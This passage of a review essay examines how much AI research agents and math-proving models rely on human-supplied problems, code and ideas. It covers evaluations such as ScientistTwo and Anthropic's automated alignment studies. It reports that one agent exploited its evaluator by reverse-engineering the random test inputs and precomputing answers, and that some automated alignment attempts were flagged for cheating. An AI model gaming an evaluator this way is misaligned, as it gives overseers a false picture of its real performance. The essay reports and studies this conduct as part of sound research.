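It is harder to say whether the methods belong to new families, and experts describe the unit distance proof differently. Bloom calls the construction a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's grid. Shankar thinks it changes the paradigm quite a bit and shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Fields of growing degree are arguably a new family compared with the grid and its known variants, but the tools already existed in the wider literature and only their use in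 this problem was new. Bubeck seems to be comparing the proof with that wider literature in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, saying that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

According to Quanta, the Navier–Stokes proof completes Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method, so it belongs to an existing family of methods. The 3-SAT algorithm probably starts a new family for that problem, since earlier algorithms reduced the constant c without eliminating it, but it uses techniques from elsewhere. There were no earlier counterexamples to compare with the Jacobian map. For Yang–Mills, whether the method is new depends on the attribution that the committee found missing.

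None of the five produced a new question. People had posed all of the problems years before, and Bloom thinks the unit distance proof introduced no powerful new geometric tools. People also asked the follow-up questions. Sawin asked whether the construction extends to distinct distances or to three dimensions and found serious obstacles to both, and Tao looked for reasons behind the Jacobian map. But in these runs people asked the models for answers, so a model that could have posed a good question had little occasion to do so. As in the circle puzzle, this limit comes from how the task was formulated, and the results provide little evidence about what the models could do under a different formulation.

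### What successful proofs leave out

These cases show which human work went into a proof, but they don't measure seed dependence, because nobody has repeated a run with that work removed. A test for the unit distance problem would need a model that had never read about class field towers, the structures that Golod and Shafarevich's theorem provides. That model might fail, or it might rediscover the towers with more computation. The finished proof is consistent with both outcomes. Reading a proof for its sources can also mislead, since a model may reach a known idea without using the paper that contains it.

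Published accounts rarely include failed attempts. Wood warns that the unit distance result "does not show us all the times" that AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI ran the model behind that result on a collection of Erdős problems and announced one solution. It later measured how often its models solve the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing, but this is evidence of reliability only on a problem it already knew its models could solve. In the September effort, more than half of the 300 billion output tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. The announcement reports the Euler solution but not how the other attempts ended.

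People also chose the problems, and the successes may reflect what kind of problem suits these systems. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, observes that the best autonomous results have come from going through entire lists of problems and solving some of them. He suggests that a famous problem might have a fairly short solution that everyone had missed, either because specialists settled on a wrong belief about the answer or because the solution needs ideas from a field they don't know. The unit distance problem fits both descriptions. A system that draws on many fields and tries unpopular approaches can do very well on such problems, but this doesn't show how well it would do on problems that need ideas not yet found in any field.

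Each of the five results also constructs an object (a set of points, a map, a flow, a quantum theory or an algorithm). Gowers at first misunderstood the unit distance result as a proof that Erdős was right, and he was relieved to learn that it was a counterexample. He could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, while a proof would have required a major new idea. Five cases chosen for their fame can't settle whether AI is better at constructions than at other proofs. But constructions are easier to assemble from existing parts, so these results are weak evidence that a model can do without such parts.

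## Machine learning research carried out by AI agents

Machine learning researchers propose a way to build, train or run a model, test it on benchmarks and write up the results. AI agents can now do each step. No automated checker can settle whether an experimental paper is correct, let alone whether it was worth writing, so the evidence about these agents depends heavily on who judged their work. It also depends on how much people decided before the agent started. Some agents received a working program and a score to raise, while others received a research question or only a sentence or two about where to look for one.

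### Thirty-six tasks with a program to improve

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 36 tasks. Fifteen tasks were about making software systems faster, ten were puzzles, seven involved developing a model and four involved code for graphics processors. Each task came with a starting program that was correct but deliberately poor, and a time limit of 2 to 12 hours. An evaluator scored the final program from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting program and an expert's solution. Every model attempted every task three times, for a total of 756 runs. The study used about $100,000 of model time.

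Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.74. To find out whether such scores came from new ideas, Li and colleagues took the best of each model's three solutions to each task, 252 in all. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each solution with its starting program, read the agent's log and journal, and put the solution into one of eight categories.

A solution could be labelled a "novel approach" only if a competent practitioner would not recognise its core idea as a known technique for that task. Skilful use of a textbook method didn't qualify, nor did a combination of a dozen known tricks. In doubtful cases the model had to choose another label. The researchers then reviewed by hand every solution labelled novel, which left three of all 252 solutions (1.2 per cent) with that label. The largest group, 111 solutions, combined several known optimisations. Another 16 exploited the evaluator. In one run,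 an agent that had to measure the differences between a million pairs of strings worked out how the test program generated its random strings. It computed every answer during the warm-up and looked them up once timing began.

One of the three novel solutions came from a model called LongCat-2.0. The task was to push an image classifier's accuracy below 12 per cent by flipping as few bits as possible in its stored weights. The standard method uses gradients to rank the bits by how much damage each would do. LongCat looked at the structure of the network instead. It found a small set of bits in the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing between other layers, that acted as a chokepoint for the whole network. This is arguably a new family of methods for the task, though Li and colleagues say that all three novel solutions used only familiar components, in an unusual way.

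The figure of 1.2 per cent is probably too low, even by the study's own rule. The manual review could remove the label from solutions wrongly given it, but couldn't find novel solutions that the model had put in another category. Li and colleagues also examined only the highest-scoring of every three runs, which may have left out new ideas that scored poorly. On the other hand, an example of a novel reformulation in the labelling model's instructions is a bit-flip attack recast as a search for the weight whose loss makes the network collapse. This nearly describes LongCat's solution, so the model may have been more likely to label it novel than other new ideas.

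It is also unclear what share to expect. No people attempted the tasks under the same conditions, and a human engineer with eight hours to speed up a program would probably use known techniques too. The tasks rewarded speed and accuracy, so agents had no reason to look for a new method when a standard one would work.

Li and colleagues didn't vary the starting programs, so their study doesn't measure how much the results depended on those programs. On average, the first version that an agent submitted for scoring reached between 45 and 84 per cent of the run's best score, depending on the model. The agents had received little feedback by then, so much of that score presumably came from techniques they already knew from their training data.

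The researchers also tested how much agents depend on their own earlier work. They stopped runs near the midpoint, kept the current program, and had two copies of the agent continue from it, one with its memory intact and one with its notes, conversation and code comments erased. For six of the seven models, the next version of the program was better on average with memory, by between 0.04 and 0.15 points. In a few cases, though, memory held the agent back. One DeepSeek agent had tried a stronger algorithm once, found it slow and given up on it. The copy without memory tried it again and got it to work.

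### Research questions without a starting program

Giving up too early did far more damage when agents had no program to improve and no score to guide them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to an agent each. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agent couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

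The first question, which is close to alignment research, was whether people can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The second was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as TabPFN. These models become less accurate, without warning, when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design a detector that raises an alarm only when the difference does real harm to accuracy.

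Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of credit for its own use, more credit for graphics processors, and full web access. It did the engineering without human help, except with one fault in the surrounding software. But the graders gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and interesting, and similar to the ones the graders themselves had started with. The agents did worse once these hypotheses failed. The detector agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, with more than four days left. It then wrote a paper arguing that nothing inside such a model can improve a detector, which one grader called a "proof by example" fallacy. The personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration across three methods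 but settled on one after five. The agents mostly tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, so an idea could fail because the test was too weak to show that it worked.

Both agents could ask AI reviewers for criticism. Their own review tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections the human graders later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, one of the graders, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Neither agent started over, although both had more than half of their credit left and could have launched copies of themselves with no memory of the failed attempts.

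The way people wrote the questions may partly explain why the first hypotheses were good. Kirgis and colleagues say that the papers' authors gave no hints about promising paths. But the brief for the detector lists four useful properties of these models, for instance that a program can calculate how their outputs depend on their internal values, and it says that a detector that ignores these properties wastes information. The brief therefore gave a research direction from people who knew the problem well, though it offered no help once the obvious ways of using those properties had failed.

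The brief also affected what counted as an answer. The detector agent found a test that beat two published methods on artificial data, but its accuracy dropped sharply on real data. The test used only the model's predictions, but the question asked for a method that worked because of something special about these models. The agents also had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards sweeping negative claims.

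Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they published the reviews and most of the logs so that others can check their interpretation. They repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own coding tool. That agent found a better dataset but spent its credit in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and again produced nothing new. More capable models have come out since, but nobody has published a repeat of the experiment with them.

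### Starting from the best published method

A system called ScientistTwo avoids most of these difficulties by starting from a method that already works. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistTwo*, gave it 107 problems from papers accepted at leading machine learning conferences, each with the best human method and its code. For each problem, the system does the following:

1. It lists the weaknesses of the human method and proposes ideas to fix them, ranked by an automatic novelty score.
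2. It reproduces the human results on part of the benchmark and tests its best-ranked ideas on the same part. Ideas that do well go on to the full benchmark.
3. It develops new ideas from the results, and in each round it also tries some of its original ideas that it hasn't tested yet.
4. It removes parts of the winning method one at a time to see which of them matter.
5. It writes a paper, has an AI reviewer criticise it and runs further experiments in response.

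ScientistTwo beat the human method on 86 of the 107 problems. The average improvement was 25.2 per cent, but the median was only 7.7 per cent, because a few very large gains raised the average. Both figures leave out the 21 problems on which the system failed. If those count as zero, the average falls to about 20 per cent. Each problem took about two and a half days and cost $3,765 on average.

One of ScientistTwo's methods forecasts quantities such as electricity use by looking up similar stretches of past data. The human method it started from treats each retrieved stretch as a single block. ScientistTwo's version splits the stretch into slow and fast changes, weights each separately, and ignores the retrieved data when they don't help. This lowered the average squared error from 0.1940 to 0.1892, or about 2.5 per cent. Splitting a signal by frequency and weighting the parts are standard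 techniques, so this is an intelligent repair of the human method that stays within the same family. Nam and colleagues describe going beyond "local algorithmic refinements" as future work.

Nine experienced researchers compared 33 of the papers with the human papers they were based on. They rated the two groups equal overall, but slightly preferred the methods in the human papers and the experiments in ScientistTwo's. An outside AI reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, accepted 72 per cent of all 86 papers. This is weaker evidence, because Kirgis and colleagues found that the same tool was the most lenient of those they tried and recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the human experts later rejected.

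Nam and colleagues also tried replacing the human starting method with a machine-made one. On the problem of splitting text into tokens as it arrives, ScientistTwo improved on the human method by 10.9 per cent. Starting from its own result, it gained another 9.6 per cent, and then 8.2 per cent more. So the system didn't need a new human method for each round, though it still needed the problem and the benchmark. This is a single example, and it began with a human method. No run started without an existing method, so nobody knows how much worse ScientistTwo would have done from the problem alone.

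### How much is tuning

Some published methods can be improved without inventing a new one. Nam and colleagues compared ScientistTwo with AutoSOTA, an earlier system that mostly searches for better settings in existing code. On the same 33 problems from NeurIPS, the median improvement was 7.0 per cent for ScientistTwo and 3.7 per cent for AutoSOTA. On four problems from another conference, ICLR, AutoSOTA did better, with 5.0 per cent against 2.2 per cent for ScientistTwo. Nam and colleagues found that each of AutoSOTA's changes to the ICLR papers altered only the configuration, by a few lines at most. Four problems are too few to show which approach is better, but the results suggest that published methods can often be improved by adjusting a few numbers.

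Much simpler software can also find such gains. Classical search algorithms, which don't use a language model, have for years tuned hyperparameters, the settings that people fix before training, such as how fast a model learns. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compares these algorithms with agents using autoresearch, a program by Andrej Karpathy in which an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model and keeps the changes that help.

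Classical search algorithms and AI agents start from different human work. A classical algorithm can adjust only the settings that people have listed, within the ranges they allow, whereas an agent can rewrite the code and add settings that nobody listed. If the classical algorithm does as well as the agent on the same budget, the person who wrote the list had already identified what mattered. Even if the agent does better, someone still has to read its edits, because it may only have chosen better values for the listed settings.

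### The same model with two different starts

Opus 4.8 wrote the code in most of ScientistTwo's runs and was also the model behind the two rejected papers, and the budgets were similar. Expert readers judged that ScientistTwo's papers matched accepted human work, while the two rejected papers failed badly.

The different starting points probably explain part of this. A published method comes with datasets, measures of success, working code and a score to beat, and its publication shows that the problem is tractable. An agent that starts from one can quickly see when an idea fails and try another. The agents in the open-ended studies had to build their own tests, and a badly built test can reject a good idea.

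ScientistTwo's scaffold may matter just as much. It makes the system keep untried ideas and return to them in every round, which the other agents failed to do. A scaffold like that might have kept the detector agent from settling on a negative result on its first day. The judges also differed, since ScientistTwo's reviewers had not necessarily worked on the problems themselves. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run ScientistTwo on an open question or give the open-ended agents a published method to improve.

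### From code templates to a sentence about the field

With earlier systems, too, people gradually had to provide less of the starting work. The system in *The AI Scientist* (2024) could go from an idea to a finished paper, but people first had to write a code template that ran a small experiment. One template, for example, trained a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. The system proposed changes to the experiment, discarded any that were too close to published work, tested the rest and wrote them up.

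*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) dropped the templates because they limited the system's autonomy and someone had to prepare them for each new topic. The new version wrote its own code and used a branching search to explore many experiments, partly because the old version's experiments had often been short-sighted. Its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Removing the templates therefore didn't prevent the system from producing a passable paper. Whether it raised or lowered quality is harder to tell, because the developers added the branching search at the same time. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) still presents both modes, one that extends human code and a more open-ended one that works with much less guidance.

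Even without templates, people chose the subfield and picked the most promising papers to submit. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, tried to hand both choices to a coding agent. The agent lists possible research questions, selects one, does the study on a laptop and writes the paper. Fujimura reports every run, successful or not.

During development, Fujimura ran the system 13 times, changing the instructions along the way. When the instructions set the field as computer science, the agent tended to choose topics such as caches and document retrieval. In one such run, 7 of its 15 candidate questions concerned compression, storage and similar matters, apparently because the instructions limited how much storage the agent could use. When the instructions named future AI research agents as the readers, most of Claude Opus 5.5's candidate questions were about the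 behaviour of AI models and research practice (16 of 19 in one run and 15 of 18 in the next).

The largest shift came when Fujimura removed the field and added a sentence that suggested finding or helping to solve societal problems with open data. The same model had produced no candidates about societal problems in the two previous runs, but now 14 of 15 were about them, and the topic of the chosen study changed from caches to chemical pollution in drinking water. This wasn't a controlled experiment, because the same revision also told the agent not to take its topics from its own working limits and named a different readership. Each version was run only once, so some of the difference could be chance, but a shift from none to 14 is hard to explain by chance alone.

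Two consecutive runs with nearly identical instructions about the research area produced seven matching pairs of questions, although neither run could see the other. This model evidently tends to have these ideas when it reads those instructions, so a thousand runs might yield far fewer than a thousand times as many different ideas as one run.

Fujimura then stopped changing the system and reported five runs with GPT-6.1 Sol. The agents proposed 77 questions, all about society or the environment, and completed all five studies without human advice. Four of the five studies used the same recent kind of data, numerical summaries that AI models produce from satellite images. One tested whether these summaries help to match wetlands with similar water conditions. The studies overlapped partly because the instructions told the agents to start from technologies that became possible around 2024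 or later and to choose questions they could check against public data, and few technologies meet both conditions.

These agents produced new questions, which program searches and theorem provers normally have no opportunity to do. But the human contribution was more than a sentence or two, because the agent also received about 7,300 words of general instructions and a 2,400-word procedure for finding a question, which listed common mistakes from earlier runs. It is also unclear how good the questions were, since only AI models reviewed the papers. Gemini 4 Argon gave them 5.4 out of 10 on average and Muse Wonder gave them 4.1, and both scored novelty lower than correctness. In 19 of 20 reviews, the reviewer thought the study's design made its main answer partly predictable.

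In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave people an even smaller role, though the work was in optimisation theory and physical science. They gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field, access to the literature and an instruction to make useful progress without stopping, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written more notes, drafts and proofs than the two researchers expect they can review in several months. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and they don't claim that all of the work is new. The experiment shows that agents can choose their own problems and keep working, but nobody has finished the review needed to judge whether those problems matter.

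Claims of novelty are generally hard to check in this field. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 research systems, most of them for computational research. They found that 83 per cent had released their code, but only 38 per cent reported any method for checking whether their results were new rather than rediscovered. The second figure is approximate because the people who classified the systems agreed less on novelty than on code.

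### Completing a task and choosing one

AI companies often point to work that agents have completed when they describe their progress towards automated research. Kirgis and colleagues give two examples. In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Anthropic has cited Claude's rising success rate in open-ended coding sessions as evidence that AI is starting to improve itself. A language model judged whether those sessions succeeded.

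This kind of success rate measures how often an agent completes the tasks people give it. But someone has already decided that each task is worth doing and probably possible, and what a finished result would look like. Those decisions can matter more than the work itself. Suppose that one in ten possible projects would produce a useful result if completed. An agent that completes every project but chooses them at random will get a useful result a tenth of the time. An agent that completes only half of its projects will get one five times as often if a person with perfect judgement chooses them. The open-ended studies were close to the first case, because the agents finished nearly all of the engineering but the papers were still of little use.

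A completion rate also depends on which tasks people delegate. Researchers learn what agents are good at, and if they delegate more of that work, the rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. The rate can also stay flat while agents improve, if researchers start delegating harder tasks. It doesn't measure whether an agent could have proposed the task in either case.

By completing tasks, agents can still affect which ideas people try. A researcher whose agents do most of the engineering can test ideas that would once have taken too long, including unusual ones that nobody would have spent a month on. The agents would then help research move away from its starting points, even if every idea came from a person.

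## Alignment experiments with and without human research ideas

Anthropic published two studies in 2026 that tested whether agents doing alignment research need people to tell them what to try. In both, agents worked on the same problem with or without a research direction, and the results seem to conflict. In the April study, agents that each received a different, vague direction did much better than agents that received none. In the August study, agents that started from an experienced researcher's detailed idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

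### Learning from a weaker teacher

The April study, by Wen and colleagues, was about weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, and some of their judgements of those systems' work will be wrong. Researchers simulate this with two language models. A small "teacher" labels training examples, often wrongly, and a larger "student" learns from the labels. The goal is for the student to end up better than its teacher.

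In the main task, the models had to pick the better of two chat replies. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the student had 4 billion. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

All three terms measure performance on test questions, and the ceiling is the student's score when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60 per cent of the questions right and the ceiling is 80 per cent. A student that gets 65 per cent right has recovered a quarter of the gap, so its PGR is 0.25. A student that does no better than its teacher has a PGR of 0.

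Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97. The run cost about $18,000. With the percentages in the example, the researchers' student would get 64.6 per cent of the questions right and the agents' student 79.4 per cent.

The agents started with a lot of human work. People chose the problem, models, data and score, and supplied code for training and running models, along with working versions of the published methods. The agents could also read each other's findings and copy each other's programs. Every run had the baseline code, so nobody knows how much worse the agents would have done without it.

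The comparison with the two researchers also favours the agents. The researchers only tuned known methods, while the agents could try anything. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, about seven times what two people would work in seven eight-hour days. They could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly choosing methods by their test scores. Some of the 0.97 may therefore reflect luck.

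### A method the agents found

One of the agents' methods, called EM Posterior, reached a PGR of 0.78. It tries to work out which of the teacher's labels are wrong:

1. It asks the untrained student which reply is better, in several wordings and with the replies in both orders, and records how strongly the student prefers one of them.
2. For each example, it notes how confident the teacher is, how strong and stable the student's preference is, and whether the two models agree.
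3. From these features it estimates how often the teacher mislabels examples of each kind. It has no correct labels to compare with, so it looks for the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
4. It uses Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's label with the student's preference, which gives a probability that each reply is the better one.
5. It trains the student on these probabilities, uses the trained student to improve its estimate of the teacher's error rates, and goes through the cycle a second time.

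For example, suppose the student gives reply A a 70 per cent chance of being better than reply B, but the teacher picks B. Suppose also that on similar examples, the teacher picks B 60 per cent of the time when B is better and 40 per cent of the time when A is better. The probability that A is better is then (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), or about 0.61, so the student trains on a label that favours A even though the teacher picked B.

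Statisticians have long corrected unreliable labels in this general way, so the method applies known tools to a newer problem. Wen and colleagues call most of the agents' ideas intuitive and simple, but they describe one, Overlap Density, as "alien". It keeps the half of the training examples on which the teacher's labels best fit the student's representation of the data. A label fits well if, for example, other examples that the student represents similarly have the same label. The method also favours examples on which the teacher is moderately unsure. It reached 0.75. Its components are standard, though few people would have thought to combine them this way. The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, so they went beyond what these particular people would have tried, which is easier than going beyond the published literature.

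### Nine vague directions against none

The nine agents that reached a PGR of 0.97 each had a different suggested research direction, such as using interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model, or giving some training examples more weight than others. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers deliberately kept these suggestions ambiguous. A second team of nine agents had the same tools but no directions. It progressed more slowly and finished with a PGR just under 0.69, almost three times the human result.

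So the agents could make most of their improvement over the human result without any direction, but the directions still added a lot. Wen and colleagues think they helped by keeping the agents' ideas diverse. To measure diversity, they had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven method families, such as self-training, data filtering and ensembles. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the families in use at each moment:

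H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i. If nine agents work in nine different families, the entropy is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. If six work on self-training and three on ensembles, it is 0.9 bits, and if all nine work in one family, it is zero. The undirected team soon concentrated on a few families, mainly self-training, and its entropy fell sharply, while the directed team stayed spread out.

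This is only one team per condition, and agents that share findings don't count as nine independent trials. The directions also both spread the agents out and told them what to try, and one direction may simply have been a good hint. The best method that Wen and colleagues describe in detail, with a PGR of 0.93, starts by looking for a "truth direction" in the student's internal representations, an idea that a hint about interpretability might produce. The study had no team of nine agents that all had the same good hint, which would have helped separate the two effects.

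More detailed guidance made results worse in earlier development runs. When the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance, agents working from it made much less progress. Many of the ideas were again forms of self-training. Others sounded principled but didn't work, and the agents kept spending computing time on them after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have moved on. A fixed sequence of steps (propose, plan, write code, test, train) also made results worse, since it rushed agents into full experiments before they had checked an idea with a small experiment. Wen and colleagues didn't confirm these observations at full scale. The specific ideas also came from a model, so this result doesn't show that specific ideas from people would do harm.

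### Other tasks and a production model

A PGR of 0.97 on one set of chat data could come from tricks that work only on that data. To check, the researchers applied two of the agents' methods to two other tasks: judging whether solutions to maths problems are correct and judging whether code is correct. They could adjust settings but not change the methods.

| Method | Chat replies | Maths | Code |
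|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second method | not given | 0.75 | below 0 |

The best method worked on both new tasks, and its result on code was still about double the human result. The second-best method made the student worse than its teacher on code. It relied on the untrained student's predictions, which were much less accurate on code than on maths.

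EM Posterior also relies on those opinions, and it is the method the researchers tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues found that the model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect their way of asking for these preferences was too simple, since the model had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. Anthropic calls EM Posterior the agents' most effective method, although its PGR of 0.78 was well below the best. The failure is therefore weak evidence about the agents' best work, but it shows that their methods can depend on features of the models and data the agents used to find them.

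### Ten alignment failures

In the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, agents tried to correct known faults in existing models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten alignment failures that public benchmarks already measure, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks, power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For each failure, they picked a small open model that showed it clearly.

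Before each search, four agents surveyed the literature and wrote a short recipe for every relevant published method. Five other agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of them repeated the following cycle:

1. It reads the survey, a briefing and the team's results so far, searches the web, and ranks a few possible methods.
2. It describes its first choice in a short paper, before it knows whether the method works.
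3. A monitoring model checks the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The method trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model, and the team's forum and leaderboard show the result.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. If a method closes 50 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 4 per cent on a third, the ordinary average is about 35 per cent, but the geometric mean is only 22 per cent. A method that fails to improve even one benchmark scores zero.

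The best methods closed between 26 per cent (sycophancy) and 96 per cent (reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. The methods the researchers selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced almost every failure in Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the response. A monitor found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts, and none of the cheating attempts produced a reported method.

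The improvements may have made the models worse at other tasks. An earlier version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) described the methods as "preserving general capability", which the later version changed to "largely preserving". On a test of following precise instructions, the trained models did worse than the untrained ones for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods passed the study's capability check because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

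### Thirty ideas from human researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had published on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and had to specify its training objective and data. They could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the idea, but the concept had to be their own.

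The study used these ideas as a baseline and as research directions. For the baseline, it implemented each idea, trained the target model with it and compared the resulting score with the agents' best. For the research directions, it gave a new team of agents one of the ideas to try to improve on.

The human ideas, used as a baseline, did worse than the agents' methods on all seven failures. The best human idea closed 12 per cent of the gap on sycophancy and 10 per cent on jailbreaks, while the agents' best methods closed 26 and 67 per cent. On reward hacking and social bias, every human idea scored zero. The human ideas came closest on deception, where the best one closed 68 per cent and the agents' best method closed 82 per cent. Anthropic reports a much larger difference in the averages for deception, with six human ideas closing 20 per cent and the best agent methods from several runs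 closing 85 per cent.

However, the human researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise anything, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. This difference matters more because the score is a geometric mean, so an idea that helps on three benchmarks and leaves a fourth unchanged scores zero. An idea that damages the model's other abilities too much also scores zero. A person who saw that result might fix the problem in an afternoon. Chen and colleagues treat the result as support for a division of labour in which agents find promising methods and people refine them, rather than as a direct comparison.

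Taking the highest of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates the agents' result, as it does in searches for agent designs. This effect is too small to explain the difference on jailbreaks, but it may explain some of the progress near the top of the leaderboard. In the researchers' Petri audit of four deception methods, the winning method was no safer than one from the middle of the leaderboard.

A good human idea could still save the agents hours of search. Five agents needed 14.5 hours to beat the best human idea on jailbreaks, 9.7 hours on deception, and an average of 6.4 hours across the seven alignment failures. At about $4 per agent-hour, running five agents for 6.4 hours cost roughly $130, excluding graphics processors, while eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200. So the agents could replace such an idea cheaply, but they needed many attempts and a score for each one.

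The best human idea and the best agent method for deception both record the target model's honest answer to a neutral question, then train it to give the same answer when the prompt pressures it to lie. Both write-ups cite the same earlier research on training models to answer consistently. The human version concentrates on prompts where the model gives in to the pressure. The agents' version pairs each false statement with a true one in the same wording, so the model learns to contradict only the false ones. The agents' higher score on deception therefore came from refining an approach that a human researcher had also chosen.

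### Thirty runs with a human idea and thirty without

To test the ideas as research directions, Chen and colleagues started 30 new teams, one for each idea, and instructed the agents to implement the idea faithfully, measure it and then build on it. The agents could bring in other ideas, and could drop the human one if something else clearly worked better after a fair trial. Another 30 teams worked on the same failures and models but chose their own direction.

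The two groups reached similar scores. Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers to find good methods for such problems. However, 30 runs per group may have been too few to detect a small difference, and power seeking had only one run in each group.

A further experiment, on jailbreaks only, tested whether several human ideas work better than one. It compared three kinds of team, with seven runs of each: teams with no human idea, teams whose five agents shared one idea, and teams whose agents each had a different idea. The teams without human ideas finished highest, but the differences were within the margin of error throughout.

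The extra variety from starting with five human ideas did not last. The researchers sorted the methods into eight families and measured variety as the entropy over every eleven consecutive methods. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits and teams with one shared idea at 1.5 bits, but the two were level after roughly 20 methods. In the later half of the runs, entropy was around 0.4 bits for every kind of team, including those without a human idea, so even the teams that started with five ideas were working almost entirely within one family.

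This is good evidence that the starting idea didn't limit the agents, since it didn't keep them within its own family of ideas or noticeably lower their final score. It is weaker evidence that human ideas are unnecessary, because both groups could read the same literature. The comparison tests only whether it matters who picks the first idea, and Chen and colleagues write that it "does not test whether human ideas help".

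Teams without a human idea could probably still find much of the same material in the literature survey, because the 28 researchers had built their ideas from published work, as the deception example shows. The guided teams also had to use their first attempts to test a faithful version of one idea. If the idea was poor, those attempts were largely wasted, which could also have hidden a small benefit from human ideas.

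### What every team already had

Chen and colleagues also reran the sycophancy search with parts of the agents' resources removed. All the scores below are after 150 scored methods.

| Resources | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|
| Web access, literature survey and shared forum | 23.3% |
| Survey and forum, no web access | 29.4% |
| Forum only | 20.7% |
| Web access and survey, no forum | 17.1% |

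Without web access, removing the survey lowered the score from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. This is the only direct test of how much the agents depended on the literature, with one run per condition. The team that lacked only web access scored about 6 points higher than the team with everything, which is hard to explain except by chance. Chen and colleagues say that repeated runs of the same condition differ by more than the gaps in this table. So the survey may have helped, but these figures can't establish that. Even the team with neither the survey nor web access had what Opus 4.8 had learned about alignment research in training.

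Both groups in the main comparison also received human guidance in the briefing. It defined the failure as a specific behaviour, named the benchmarks and gave a one-line hint on how to improve the score on each. For a benchmark about invented claims, the hint was to answer using only what the passage states. This is far less guidance than a researcher's full proposal, but it shows the agents what kind of change raises the score.

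The choice of benchmarks affected the results more clearly than the choice of starting idea. In one run, the agents had only one benchmark to optimise for. It tested prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model has to process. Their best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure it closed −11.9 and 2.0 per cent, although it did well on a fourth. The researchers then gave three larger teams of agents one jailbreak benchmark each. All three teams raised their scores on their own benchmarks, but on average none of the winning methods did noticeably better than the untrained model on the others. The agents needed several benchmarks that measure the same failure in different ways to find methods that generalise, and people who knew the field had to choose those benchmarks.

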